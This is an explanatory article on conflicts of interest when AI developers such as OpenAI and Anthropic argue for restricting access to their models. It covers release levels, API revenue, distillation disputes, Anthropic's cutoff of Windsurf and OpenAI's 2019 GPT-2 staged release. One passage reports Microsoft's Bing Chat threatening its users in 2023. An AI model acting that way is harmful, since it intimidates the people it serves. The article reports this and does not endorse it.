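# Conflicts of interest when AI developers argue for restricted access to their own technology

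## What is the conflict of interest when an AI developer asks for restricted access?

An AI developer is a company or laboratory that trains artificial intelligence models, the programs behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Training produces a very large set of numbers called weights, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. The developer therefore decides who else gets to use it. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Others, including OpenAI and Anthropic, keep their strongest models on computers they control and sell access. They often cite safety, arguing that criminals or hostile governments could use a freely available model for cyberattacks, fraud or weapons, and that nobody could take it back.

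That reason may be perfectly good, but it comes from the developer, which stands to earn money from the restriction. The developer also usually knows far more about the model than the people who have to decide whether to believe the developer. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Irene Solaiman (2023) grants that developers are most likely to understand their own systems, though judging a system's wider effects takes a mix of expertise that one organisation rarely has.

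Regulators are not much better placed than the public. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a circular problem with models that a developer uses only in-house. Officials have no independent way to learn that such a model exists or what it can do. They need facts such as the computing power used in training to establish that a law covers the developer, but they cannot compel the developer to provide those facts until they have established that it does.

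### A feature of the position

Medical ethics gives "conflict of interest" a narrower and more useful meaning than everyday speech, where it is an accusation. In *Understanding financial conflicts of interest* (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 1993), Dennis Thompson of Harvard University explained that a conflict exists when a professional's judgment about a primary interest, such as a patient's health, "tends to be unduly influenced by a secondary interest", such as money. The secondary interest is not wrong in itself. Doctors may want to be paid, but money becomes a problem when it outweighs the patient's health.

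Thompson (2009) returned to the definition of a conflict of interest in *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine* because people kept misreading it. A conflict is a set of circumstances, and it exists whether or not it influences anyone's decisions. A doctor who owns shares in a drug company has a conflict even if every prescription they write is correct. The usual protest ("I would never let money influence me") therefore doesn't show that there is no conflict, and critics are also wrong to treat a conflict as proof of corruption. Outsiders usually cannot establish what influenced a decision, and the person who made it may not know either.

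Thompson also answers a stronger objection, that people should judge the decision and ignore the finances. Many of those affected cannot judge the decision, and those who can may only be able to do so after the damage is done. This problem applies well to AI. If a developer withholds a model and nothing bad happens, it is equally possible that withholding it prevented harm or that the model was never dangerous.

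The American Bar Association's model *Rule 1.7* applies a similar idea to lawyers. A conflict exists where there is "a significant risk" that a personal interest will limit what a lawyer does for a client. The lawyer may sometimes continue, but only if several conditions are met, including the client's informed consent in writing. The public gives no such consent when an AI company advises it on how dangerous AI is.

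One part of the medical definition is harder to apply to AI developers, because a doctor plainly owes something to the patient, whereas a company selling software is expected to look after itself. *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* (Bero and Grundy, 2016) argues that conflicts matter for those who make expert judgments on which others rely. By that standard, a developer setting its prices only has an interest, but it has a conflict when it tells a legislature that a kind of model is too dangerous to publish, because it is then acting as an expert adviser.

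Thompson judges the severity of a conflict by how likely undue influence is and how much harm it could do. Influence is more likely when the gain is larger, the relationship is longer and the decision-maker has more discretion. The harm depends on what is at stake, how far the consequences spread and whether anyone independent can review the decision. Most of these factors count against AI developers. Access to their models is their product, so the financial tie is permanent, and in 2023 Solaiman found no common standard for responsible release and no body to set one. Yet Thompson accepts that some conflicts have to be tolerated. The scientist who holds the patent on a treatment may be the only person able to help design a valid trial of it. Similarly, excluding AI developers from the discussion of their own models would exclude most of the expertise.

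Disclosure, the standard first remedy, does little here because most people already know that OpenAI sells access to its models. As Thompson says of patients, people who learn of a conflict may also have no way to work out what it means for the advice they receive.

### From open weights to full withholding

"Restricted access" covers very different arrangements. Solaiman sorts them into six levels, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, uses seven. For judging a developer's motives, five are enough:

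| Arrangement | What outsiders can do | What the developer still decides | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Download, run and alter the model | Licence terms, which are hard to enforce | DeepSeek R1; Meta's Llama 4 |
| Staged release | Use smaller or weaker versions first | The timetable | OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 |
| Paid API | Send requests to a model on the developer's computers | Price, rules, monitoring, whom to cut off | Anthropic's Claude 4 |
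| Vetted customers | Use the model after passing a check | Who qualifies | OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber |
| Full withholding | Nothing, and perhaps not even know that the model exists | Everything | Google's Flamingo |

An API (application programming interface) is a connection through which a customer's software uses the model. "Controlled access" means any arrangement in which the developer or a government decides who may use a model and how, so it covers everything here except open weights. Staged release is harder to classify because it is a schedule that may well end in open weights. A leak can also end the schedule early. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service before publishing the weights, and by Solaiman's account the weights leaked after 12 days.

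The safety argument for control is mainly that developers can correct problems after release. A developer running an API can watch for abuse, close accounts and fix a fault for every user at once. Nobody can recall published weights, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that users can remove safeguards from open-weight models far more easily than from closed ones. The report also notes that open weights let researchers examine the model for themselves, let poorer institutions build on work they could never afford, and let users keep sensitive data on their own machines.

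A developer can also restrict access partially, by vetting customers. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber gives people who defend computer systems access to stronger hacking-related abilities once they have proved who they are. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) reports OpenAI's account of extending the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. The paper raises the concern that fully closed models make defence depend on "a vendor's private allocation decisions". Vetting lets more defenders in, but the company still chooses which ones.

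Developers rarely withhold information for only one reason. Solaiman notes that they may withhold the details others would need to copy a model because of concerns about competition, intellectual property or misuse. Outsiders can't tell which of these concerns is behind a given decision.

### Is it true, do they believe it, and would the restriction help?

People arguing about these restrictions tend to conflate whether the danger is real, whether the developer believes it is, and whether the proposed restriction is the right remedy.

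Suppose a company that sells water filters warns a town that there is lead in its water. The company will profit if people listen. A retired neighbour with nothing to sell sincerely tells everyone that the water is fine. A laboratory then tests the water and finds lead. The company was right about the lead, but the town may still do better to replace its pipes than to buy filters.

Whether an AI model poses a real danger depends on what it can do and what people could do without it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "marginal risk" for the risk a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. Testing gives only part of the answer, because testers may lack the access they need, and failing to find a danger does not show that it is small. Small added risks can also add up over successive releases, even if each release looks acceptable by itself.

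A developer has a conflict of interest whether or not it believes its own warning. Its sincerity still matters to people who cannot run the tests and have to decide how much weight to give its word, because a company that doubts its own warning deserves less trust. But even a sincere company can convince itself of a false claim that is profitable.

The proposed restriction needs its own justification, separate from the evidence of danger, and in these disputes it often doesn't get one. A model that helps people break into computer networks might justify a delay, an identity check or complete secrecy, and these differ enormously in how much they burden everyone else. Even a real danger doesn't establish that the company should control access, since a government or an independent body might do that instead. Withholding a model's weights may also provide only months of preparation. At the start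 of 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open ones.

### The interest runs both ways

Bero and Grundy's rule of thumb is that a conflict of interest, unlike an ordinary interest, pushes in a consistent direction within a given set of circumstances. Industry funding, for example, biases studies towards the sponsor's product, even after researchers allow for differences in method. An AI developer's circumstances keep changing. The same company has reason to overstate danger when it wants lawmakers to restrict its rivals' open models and to understate it when selling a model to a hospital.

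The second temptation is more familiar from other industries. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, argues that people whose careers, funding and stock options depend on unobstructed AI development will struggle to accept that their product might be unsafe, and compares them with tobacco and oil companies. (Yampolskiy works on AI safety, a field that would shrink if the danger turned out to be small.) Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, give a small example. In February 2023 Microsoft launched Bing Chat, an assistant that sometimes became aggressive and threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the faults but never published a report on their causes. The missing report is only weak evidence of a cover-up, but it left other researchers with less to learn from.

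Developers that release their models openly also have a conflict of interest, because a company whose business is built on free downloads has a strong incentive to conclude that they are safe. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) deals with model cards, the documents in which developers describe a model and its limits, and acknowledges that developers have incentives to present their systems favourably and to disclose selectively.

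Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which supplies chips to AI companies. On a podcast in January 2026, TechSpot reported, Huang said that company leaders who ask governments for more AI regulation have "deeply conflicted" intentions. By Thompson's definition, those leaders do have a conflict of interest, but so does Huang, because Nvidia sells more chips when more people build AI. He had also clashed with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in May 2025 over American limits on chip exports. In a July 2026 interview for Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026), Huang dismissed the idea that AI could end humanity as "complete nonsense" and urged Washington not to let "science fiction" shape policy. His financial interest doesn't make that view wrong, and neither does Amodei's make the opposite view wrong.

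Investors also have a stake. Casper and colleagues quote Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who wants governments to depart from existing rules only once they understand AI's marginal risks. They also found that *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, did not disclose five authors' ties to for-profit companies. One of the five was Meta's vice president of AI research, and the others included founders of Databricks and Together.ai. A note added to the article in October 2024 stated that several authors had "unlisted affiliations" but did not name them.

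That was a plain failure of disclosure, and readers in government were entitled to know about the ties. But it is easy to overstate the problem. The seventeen wanted a high standard of evidence before "highly committal" policy, as do many people with no company ties, and they did not oppose regulation as such. Casper and colleagues call the ties "a red flag", which seems about right. Their better argument against the article, which doesn't depend on the ties, is that its proposed milestones were so vague that nobody could tell when policymakers had met them.

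In 2005, a Scottish judge hearing a smoker's lawsuit against Imperial Tobacco considered the company's well-paid experts less biased than the smoker's unpaid ones, who had devoted their careers to the subject. People make the same complaint about researchers who have spent years warning about AI, suggesting that strong conviction can distort judgment as much as money. Bero and Grundy reject this comparison. They argue that a scientist can sell shares but cannot give up their training or beliefs, and that the effect of belief is hard to predict because researchers can become famous on either side of most questions. Money can also spread one view through a whole field. Their distinction seems right, but it is less clear when a researcher's salary depends on a conviction, as it can.

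### Does it help if nobody owns the developer?

Some developers have tried to weaken the financial motive through their legal form. An ordinary company can pay its profits to its owners, but a nonprofit cannot pay its surplus to the people who control it. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is in between, with shareholders but also directors who must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the shareholders' returns. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and in 2019 added a business with a cap on investors' profits. Anthropic is a PBC. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann gave the classic reason to trust nonprofits more in a 1980 article, which *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* (Hwang and Lund, 2025) discusses. A patient in an emergency cannot compare hospitals or check the quality of the treatment, a problem Hansmann called contract failure. A hospital with no owners to enrich has less to gain from lowering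 quality in ways the patient can't see, so the patient has some reason to prefer it. Outsiders also find it about as hard to check the dangers of an AI model.

Hwang and Lund challenge the theory by pointing out that nonprofit foundations control Carlsberg and IKEA, whose products customers can judge for themselves. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) goes further and argues that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy. Managers who cannot keep a surplus can still put in less effort at the customer's expense, and because an untrustworthy provider can adopt the nonprofit form as easily as an honest one, customers learn little from the form. The theory also fits AI imperfectly, because Hansmann was writing about people who buy a service, while many of those who rely on a developer's warnings, including lawmakers, may never have bought anything from it. A ban on paying out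 profits also does not remove the wish to be first, famous, or in charge of the technology.

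## How does a developer gain or lose by restricting access to its own model?

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives every rival a free copy of something expensive to make. Rivals can then sell access to the model too, and competition pushes the price towards the cost of the computing needed to run it. Keeping the weights private lets the developer charge more. It can also gain by hiding its methods, refusing to serve rivals, saving scarce computing power and, perhaps, impressing investors. All of these restrictions have drawbacks, which outweigh the gains in some market conditions.

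### Selling use through an API

In June 2020 OpenAI launched its first commercial product, an API for using GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. OpenAI kept these parameters (the model's weights) private and planned to charge customers for use after a free trial period. In its announcement, *OpenAI API* (2020), the company gave three reasons for not publishing its models: selling access would help pay for its research, safety and policy work; the models were so large that few organisations except big companies could run them; and an API made it easier to respond to misuse.

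OpenAI listed revenue first among its reasons for selling access through an API instead of open-sourcing the model. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) opened by contrasting this plan with OpenAI's earlier refusal to release a text generator for fear of misuse. Selling access was still partly consistent with that fear, because the API gave OpenAI controls it would have lost by releasing the weights. Staff reviewed each application before it went live, asked who its users would be, and could cut off anyone who used the API for spam or harassment.

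The argument from size is weaker because it conflicts with the argument from misuse. If only large companies could run GPT-3, most spammers could not have run it either, unless somebody hosted it for them. In a later comment on open weights to the NTIA, a US government agency, OpenAI quoted its funding and misuse reasons again.

On 22 September 2020, Microsoft (2020), which had invested in OpenAI the year before, announced that it would "exclusively license" GPT-3 for its own products and customers. The same day, OpenAI (2020) described the deal simply as a licence in *OpenAI licenses GPT-3 technology to Microsoft* and assured API users that their access would continue. By then, tens of thousands of people had applied for access to the API.

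Fear of misuse is a good reason to give a model to very few companies, but it doesn't explain why one of them should get an exclusive deal. Exclusivity is an ordinary commercial term that buyers want because it keeps competitors out. Microsoft nevertheless described its plans as a way to democratise AI. The commercial argument therefore covered the whole arrangement, including the parts that the safety argument also covered, which were withholding the weights from the public and reviewing applications.

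Selling access has since become a very large business. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. (An S-1 is the document an American company files to disclose its finances and risks before it sells shares to the public.) That figure doesn't show how much of the revenue depends on keeping the weights closed, because many customers would rather pay someone to run a model than run it themselves, even when they could download it for free.

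### Keeping the method secret

A developer can also restrict information about how it built a model. This brings in no revenue directly, but the developer gains because rivals have to spend more time and money to catch up, and customers have fewer alternatives in the meantime.

The best-known case is OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which gives detailed exam results but omits the model's size, architecture, hardware, training data, training method and training compute. OpenAI cited "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. It did not say which details it withheld for competitive reasons and which for safety.

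In The Verge's *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Vincent that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side" for withholding research. He expected that to change as models became capable of great harm, and said of OpenAI's earlier openness, "Flat out, we were wrong." Vincent also asked about copyright, since disclosing training data may give evidence to people who sue the company. Sutskever replied that training data is technology, and did not answer when asked whether OpenAI could rule out having used pirated material.

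In March 2023, Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, put safety second among the company's reasons for withholding details of GPT-4. His ranking deserves some weight because it was unflattering to a company with a safety mission. It also fits the kind of information withheld, since GPT-4's parameter count would not help a fraudster but would help a rival decide how large a model to train. It would also help a hostile government trying to build its own model, so the safety reason had some merit.

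OpenAI planned to share more details with outsiders who could advise it on how to weigh secrecy against scientific value. Jess Whittlestone, then head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told The Verge that OpenAI had good reasons for withholding details, but that individual companies should not make such decisions.

That was more than three years ago, so it would be unfair to judge present practice by it. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) credits the GPT-4 report with establishing the lasting practice of publishing test scores, safety findings and known limitations together. By 2026, leading developers disclose considerably more about the dangers of their models. Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* lists Anthropic's published scaling policy, which sets out the safeguards that more capable models require, and the risk reports on its models.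 Anthropic's S-1 also discloses its finances and ownership. These documents help outsiders judge a model's risks far more than they help anyone copy it. Anthropic has become more secretive in one respect, by limiting access to the reasoning Claude writes before answering, in order to prevent imitation.

### Training on a rival's answers

A competitor can learn a good deal from a closed model by buying access to it. In "distillation", a developer sends a strong model a very large number of questions and trains its own, weaker model on the answers. The weaker model gains some of the strong model's ability, even though the strong model's weights never leave its developer's computers.

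Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, but object when others distil them. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It gave commercial and safety reasons together: a competitor could acquire abilities for a fraction of the time and money needed to develop them, and the resulting model would probably lack Claude's protections against uses such as making biological weapons.

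The American government backed the accusation in a joint NSA, CISA and FBI advisory on distillation (September 2026). The advisory named six firms and linked their use of distillation to significantly shorter development times and lower costs. The agencies said Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. They also called distillation the core of the companies' strategy, which is a stronger claim than the published evidence supports. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures do not measure how much distillation matters to China's AI industry as a whole.

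*ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026) reports that Zhang Yiming, the founder of TikTok's owner ByteDance, banned distillation and accepted slower progress as a result, which hints at distillation's value.

Distillation is not limited to Chinese firms. On 30 April 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, OpenAI's lawyer asked him whether his AI company, xAI, had distilled OpenAI's technology. TechRound, citing The New York Times, reported that Musk said xAI had "partly" used it to train its own models, and that AI companies generally distil one another's models. Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026) called the practice common but less and less accepted. Musk's admission is good evidence about xAI because he made it in court and it embarrassed him, though "partly" could mean a little or a lot. His claim about other companies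 is weaker evidence because it also served as his excuse.

Anthropic responded by restricting access to Claude's reasoning, which is especially useful for training. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (October 2026) reported the company's estimate that distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times less of it than before. This is a clear commercial gain, and it may also be a safety gain if Anthropic is right that copies lose their protections. But written reasoning also helps honest users check an answer, and any who can no longer see it lose that help because of a defence aimed at others. The three agencies also advised developers to alter their models' answers subtly when they suspect distillation, so a wrongly suspected customer could get worse answers without knowing it.

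### Choosing customers and rationing computing power

A developer that sells access to its model can refuse to sell it to a competitor. In June 2025, Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude 3.5 and 3.7 models with less than a week's notice. Windsurf makes software that helps programmers write code, and its product already competed with Anthropic's Claude Code. Bloomberg had just reported that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion.

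After news of OpenAI's $3 billion takeover of Windsurf, Anthropic cut Windsurf's access to Claude. *Gemini 2.5 Pro June update now available in preview* quotes Anthropic as saying it was "prioritizing capacity for sustainable partnerships". A few days later, Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan was blunter: "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI" (The Decoder, *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news*, 2025). He also mentioned limited computing power.

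This case is useful because Anthropic, a safety-minded developer, used its control over access for a plainly competitive purpose and admitted it, without claiming that Windsurf was dangerous. The shortage of computing power was probably real, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic cut capacity for Windsurf in particular. Windsurf had offered to pay for the capacity. It also complained, according to The American Bazaar, that Anthropic had denied it direct access to the new Claude 4 models at launch while granting it to rival coding tools such as Cursor and Devin.

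Anthropic gave up revenue from Windsurf, but it denied a competitor its best models and kept its models' answers out of OpenAI's reach. Windsurf users on free plans and free trials lost direct access to the Claude 3.x models and could use them in Windsurf only by connecting their own access key. OpenAI's planned takeover of Windsurf later failed.

A shortage of computing power can lead a developer to restrict access even when it has no rival. Each answer from a large model takes time on expensive chips, and a developer that runs short must limit use, turn customers away or rent more capacity, often at a high price. It will then prefer the customers who pay most for each hour of computing. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion and expects the company to need more. If a developer in this position releases a new model to only a few large customers,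 outsiders can't tell from the release alone whether it did so for safety reasons or because it can't yet serve anyone else.

### Does a frightening reputation attract money?

Critics often suspect that a developer calls a model dangerous to advertise it, since a model too powerful to release sounds like one worth paying for. When a developer restricts its own model in this way, the money comes from investors, and later from customers attracted by the publicity.

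The evidence that a reputation for danger attracts investors is much weaker than the evidence for the other gains. Anthropic has raised $141 billion by Mowshowitz's count, but its sales and its models' abilities were growing quickly at the time, and either would attract investors without any warnings. Nobody has shown how much of the money, if any, came from that reputation.

Anthropic's S-1 is a reasonable source here because it was written for investors. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the filing warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But companies list risks in such filings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so including the warning doesn't make it a sales pitch. Mowshowitz, who takes the risk of extinction seriously, complains that the document mentions the subject only briefly, plays down the danger and tries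 to make Anthropic sound like a normal company. The document does much less to play down power. He reads the central business plan as using AI to build better AI, with Anthropic telling investors that it will otherwise lose to its rivals.

Anthropic pitches its technology to investors as extraordinarily powerful, but seems to prefer to mention the risk of extinction quietly. That counts against the simplest version of the critics' theory. A subtler version could still be true, in which public warnings convince investors that the technology is powerful, so the company doesn't need to repeat the danger to them.

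A reputation for caution can also deter investors. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggests that some investors may value the shares less because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Morningstar's analyst, who considers safety central to Anthropic's brand, tells investors to watch whether stronger safeguards delay products or limit what the company can earn from its best models.

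### What restriction costs

Lost sales are the most obvious cost of restricting access. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the American Department of War had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models after the two clashed over the military's use of Claude. The figure comes from the department, which was in a public dispute with the company, but Anthropic did lose business. Smaller conditions can also put customers off. Mowshowitz lists trouble over Claude Fable's data retention, the storage of what customers send to the model, among the likely reasons for Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter. He also lists unpopular models, seasonal habits and stronger competition from OpenAI, so nobody can say how much revenue the data rules cost.

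A developer that restricts access also loses free help from outside researchers. William Falcon, whose company Lightning AI makes tools for building models, asked in 2023 how those researchers were supposed to suggest fixes when GPT-4 went wrong if OpenAI kept its details secret, though he accepted that OpenAI had every right to do so. Ben Schmidt of the data company Nomic AI made a similar point about training data, comparing GPT-4 to a self-driving car that may never have been trained in snow. Sutskever agreed that people would learn more if more of them studied the models. OpenAI gave some academic institutions access, but it decided which ones and what they could examine.

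A developer that restricts access to its model may lose customers to an open one. In January 2025 DeepSeek's open-weight R1 alarmed American developers by coming close to their best models at what appeared to be a far lower cost. (The three agencies now call DeepSeek's published cost misleading, because it leaves out the price of the data it took from American models.) Within days OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was answering questions on Reddit about whether the company would publish more of its research. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025) quotes his reply in its title. Competition led OpenAI to change a policy it had kept through years of criticism from researchers. That August it published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, though it kept its strongest ones closed.

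*How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) describes how the open-weight Kimi K3 brought a year of unresolved policy debate into a single news cycle. If the agencies are right about its training data, Anthropic had unwillingly helped make a free competitor to its own product. Anthropic had already asked for government help by then. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that in July the company urged tighter export controls and argued that Chinese rivals were using distillation to close the gap.

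Open models take customers more slowly than their test scores suggest. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) credits Claude Code with 54% of the corporate market for AI coding tools and argues that it is protected mainly by how deeply customers have built it into their work. A company that has spent months connecting Claude to its systems will not replace it just because a free model scores nearly as well, so closed weights matter less to Anthropic's income than they first appear to.

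A developer that persuades officials its model is dangerous gives them a reason to decide who may use it. Fortune reported that in June 2026 Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue against an export control on its models. Axios reported that month that a planned presidential order could require companies to share new models with the government before release. A developer may welcome and even profit from rules that apply to every developer, but it loses the power to choose its own customers and launch dates.

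### When does a delay pay?

Suppose a developer has finished a new model and must choose between launching it now and waiting three months while a few vetted customers try it. The delay could be profitable or ruinous, depending on how close the nearest rival is.

If a developer launches its new model now, the model brings in $100 million a month and replaces an old one that earned $60 million a month. Until its new data centre opens in three months, the developer must also rent extra computing for $40 million a month. If it waits, it needs no extra computing, keeps earning $60 million a month from the old model, and receives another $30 million a month from the vetted customers.

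If the developer has no rival for a year, launching now would bring in $100 million a month for twelve months, less $120 million for rented computing, for a total of $1,080 million. If it waits, it would earn $90 million a month for three months and $100 million a month for the other nine, for a total of $1,170 million.

Now suppose that a rival will launch an equally good model next month. A developer that launches now earns $100 million in the first month and $80 million a month after that, because it keeps most of its new customers. If it waits three months, it earns $90 million in the first month and $50 million in each of the next two, as customers leave for the rival. Many of them stay with the rival after the developer launches, so it still earns only $50 million a month for the rest of the year.

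| Invented example, first year, $ million | Launch now | Wait three months | Effect of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival for a year | 1,080 | 1,170 | +90 |
| Rival launches next month | 860 | 640 | −220 |

Even for a leader without a rival, waiting is profitable only if it brings some other saving or gain. Here it saves the cost of renting computing power. If the developer already had enough computing power, launching now would earn $1,200 million and waiting would cost it $30 million. A critic who claims that a company profited from holding a model back should therefore be able to name what it saved or gained. Greed is a weaker explanation when a company waits while a rival is about to launch, because the delay loses it money.

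Real leads fall between the two cases. PitchBook estimates that a lead on standard tests has a half-life of six to twelve months. *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to match the capabilities of its restricted Claude Mythos Preview within six to twelve months. A three-month delay would use up a quarter to a half of such a lead. That may be why, by Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, Anthropic supports slowing the development of the most advanced models but will not do it alone.

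## Why did OpenAI withhold GPT-2 in 2019?

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, then a nonprofit research laboratory, announced a language model called GPT-2 and declined to publish most of it. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, and OpenAI had trained it on 8 million web pages to predict the next word of a text. By doing this repeatedly, the model could continue an opening sentence for a page or more.

*Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2, acknowledged that the model repeated itself, changed the subject abruptly and sometimes described fires burning under water. On familiar topics such as Brexit, it produced reasonable text about half the time. OpenAI nevertheless feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online, fill social media with fake or abusive posts, and automate spam and phishing. It therefore withheld the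 full model's weights, the training data and the training code, and published a technical paper, some code for generating text and a much smaller model.

OpenAI called its decision to withhold the model an experiment and wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It conceded that some researchers could reproduce the model, and hoped only to limit how many organisations did so at first and to give the field time to discuss what such models might do. Most newspaper readers saw a much stronger claim, that the model was too dangerous to release. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, three of the seven people who wrote the announcement, later helped to found Anthropic.

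### From refusal to staged release

In February, OpenAI promised to discuss its strategy again in six months but set no date for publishing the full model. In May, it adopted a staged release. It published a larger version and gave the two largest to selected partners. OpenAI reasoned that the newly published version was riskier than the first but much less risky than the full model, and that many groups could already train a similar one.

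| Date in 2019 | Largest version open to everyone | Share of full size | What else OpenAI provided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | 8% | Technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Samples of output from all four sizes; full model for partners |
| August | 774 million | 50% | Six-month report; a model legal agreement for sharing |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | A program for detecting GPT-2's text |

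(OpenAI first gave the two smallest sizes as 117 and 345 million, and later corrected its count.)

When OpenAI published the full model in November, it wrote that it had "continued with our original staged release plan", but the February announcement contained no such plan. OpenAI worked out the stages later, while critics were complaining that it had set no end date for withholding the model.

### What OpenAI found out about misuse

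By August, four outside groups were testing the model. Cornell University studied whether people believed its text, the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism studied how extremists could use it, the University of Oregon looked for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin tried to detect its output.

Cornell researchers showed people news articles, and OpenAI reported that 72% of one group found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from *The New York Times*. But a person had selected the better passages as GPT-2 wrote, to imitate a real disinformation campaign, so the 72% reflects both GPT-2's writing and human editing. In a later Cornell survey, people rated the credibility of text from the 355-million-parameter version at 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million-parameter version at 6.72 and the full model at 6.91. OpenAI cited the small increase between the last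 two as a reason to release the full model.

The Middlebury team fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing, and the models generated propaganda for all four ideologies. This showed that an extremist group could use GPT-2 in the same way, but it was not evidence that any group had done so.

GPT-2's text turned out to be hard to detect reliably. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but a detector with that accuracy could wrongly flag many human posts on a large website. Suppose a website receives a million posts, of which GPT-2 wrote 10,000, and the detector correctly classifies 95% of both the human and the generated posts. It catches 9,500 fakes but also flags 49,500 posts by real people, so about five in six of the posts it flags are human. At 99.9% accuracy, it would catch 9,990 fakes and wrongly flag only 990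 posts. OpenAI thought in August that a working system would need accuracy of 99.9% to 99.99%.

By November, OpenAI had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but had found no strong evidence that anyone had done so. It admitted that it could not know of every threat, and successful spammers have no reason to disclose their methods. Still, the 774-million-parameter version had been public since August, and its text was nearly as convincing as the full model's. If GPT-2 had greatly helped propagandists, some sign would probably have appeared. OpenAI's fear in February was reasonable for language models in general but overstated the risk from GPT-2.

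### The charge of publicity-seeking

Within days, many researchers were annoyed, above all by how OpenAI had handled the press. It had briefed selected journalists in advance, who agreed not to publish before a set time, and had let some of them try the full model. One headline read "Brace for the robot apocalypse". Matt Gardner, a language researcher, complained on Twitter that journalists had seen the large model while no researcher he knew of had, and concluded that OpenAI "intentionally blew it up".

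The Next Web pointed out that such agreements are routine. It put more blame on OpenAI's email to journalists, which combined news of a particular model with a discussion of whether laboratories should publish models at all. OpenAI's representatives later explained that they had been unsure whether GPT-2 was safe but had never known it to be dangerous, and that they were more worried about text generators in general. Most people who saw the headlines probably did not read that explanation.

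Critics also thought the technology was too ordinary to justify such alarm. GPT-2 was essentially OpenAI's earlier GPT model with more than ten times the parameters, trained on more than ten times the data. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, joked that every new human could also spread fake news and asked whether people should stop having babies.

A more serious complaint was that nobody outside OpenAI could check how dangerous GPT-2 was. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, said that OpenAI had published a list of possible harms instead of a rigorous risk assessment, and had withheld what others would need to make one. It also objected to OpenAI's phrase "responsible disclosure". In computer security, a researcher who finds a flaw keeps it quiet until the software's maker has fixed it, and then publishes. With GPT-2, there was no software maker who could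 fix society's exposure to fake text, and OpenAI had set no date for publication.

Hugh Zhang argued for releasing GPT-2 in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, an article in the online AI magazine The Gradient, where he was an editor. He distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as Photoshop. He argued that people can protect themselves from deception if they know it is possible, so secrecy makes it worse. He also suspected that OpenAI's hand-picked samples made the model look better than it was. He later added a correction after Alec Radford, one of GPT-2's creators, told him he had linked to the wrong page, and the unselected samples were much closer to the hand-picked ones than he had thought. Zhang suggested that if OpenAI was worried, it should commit to releasing the model by a specific date.

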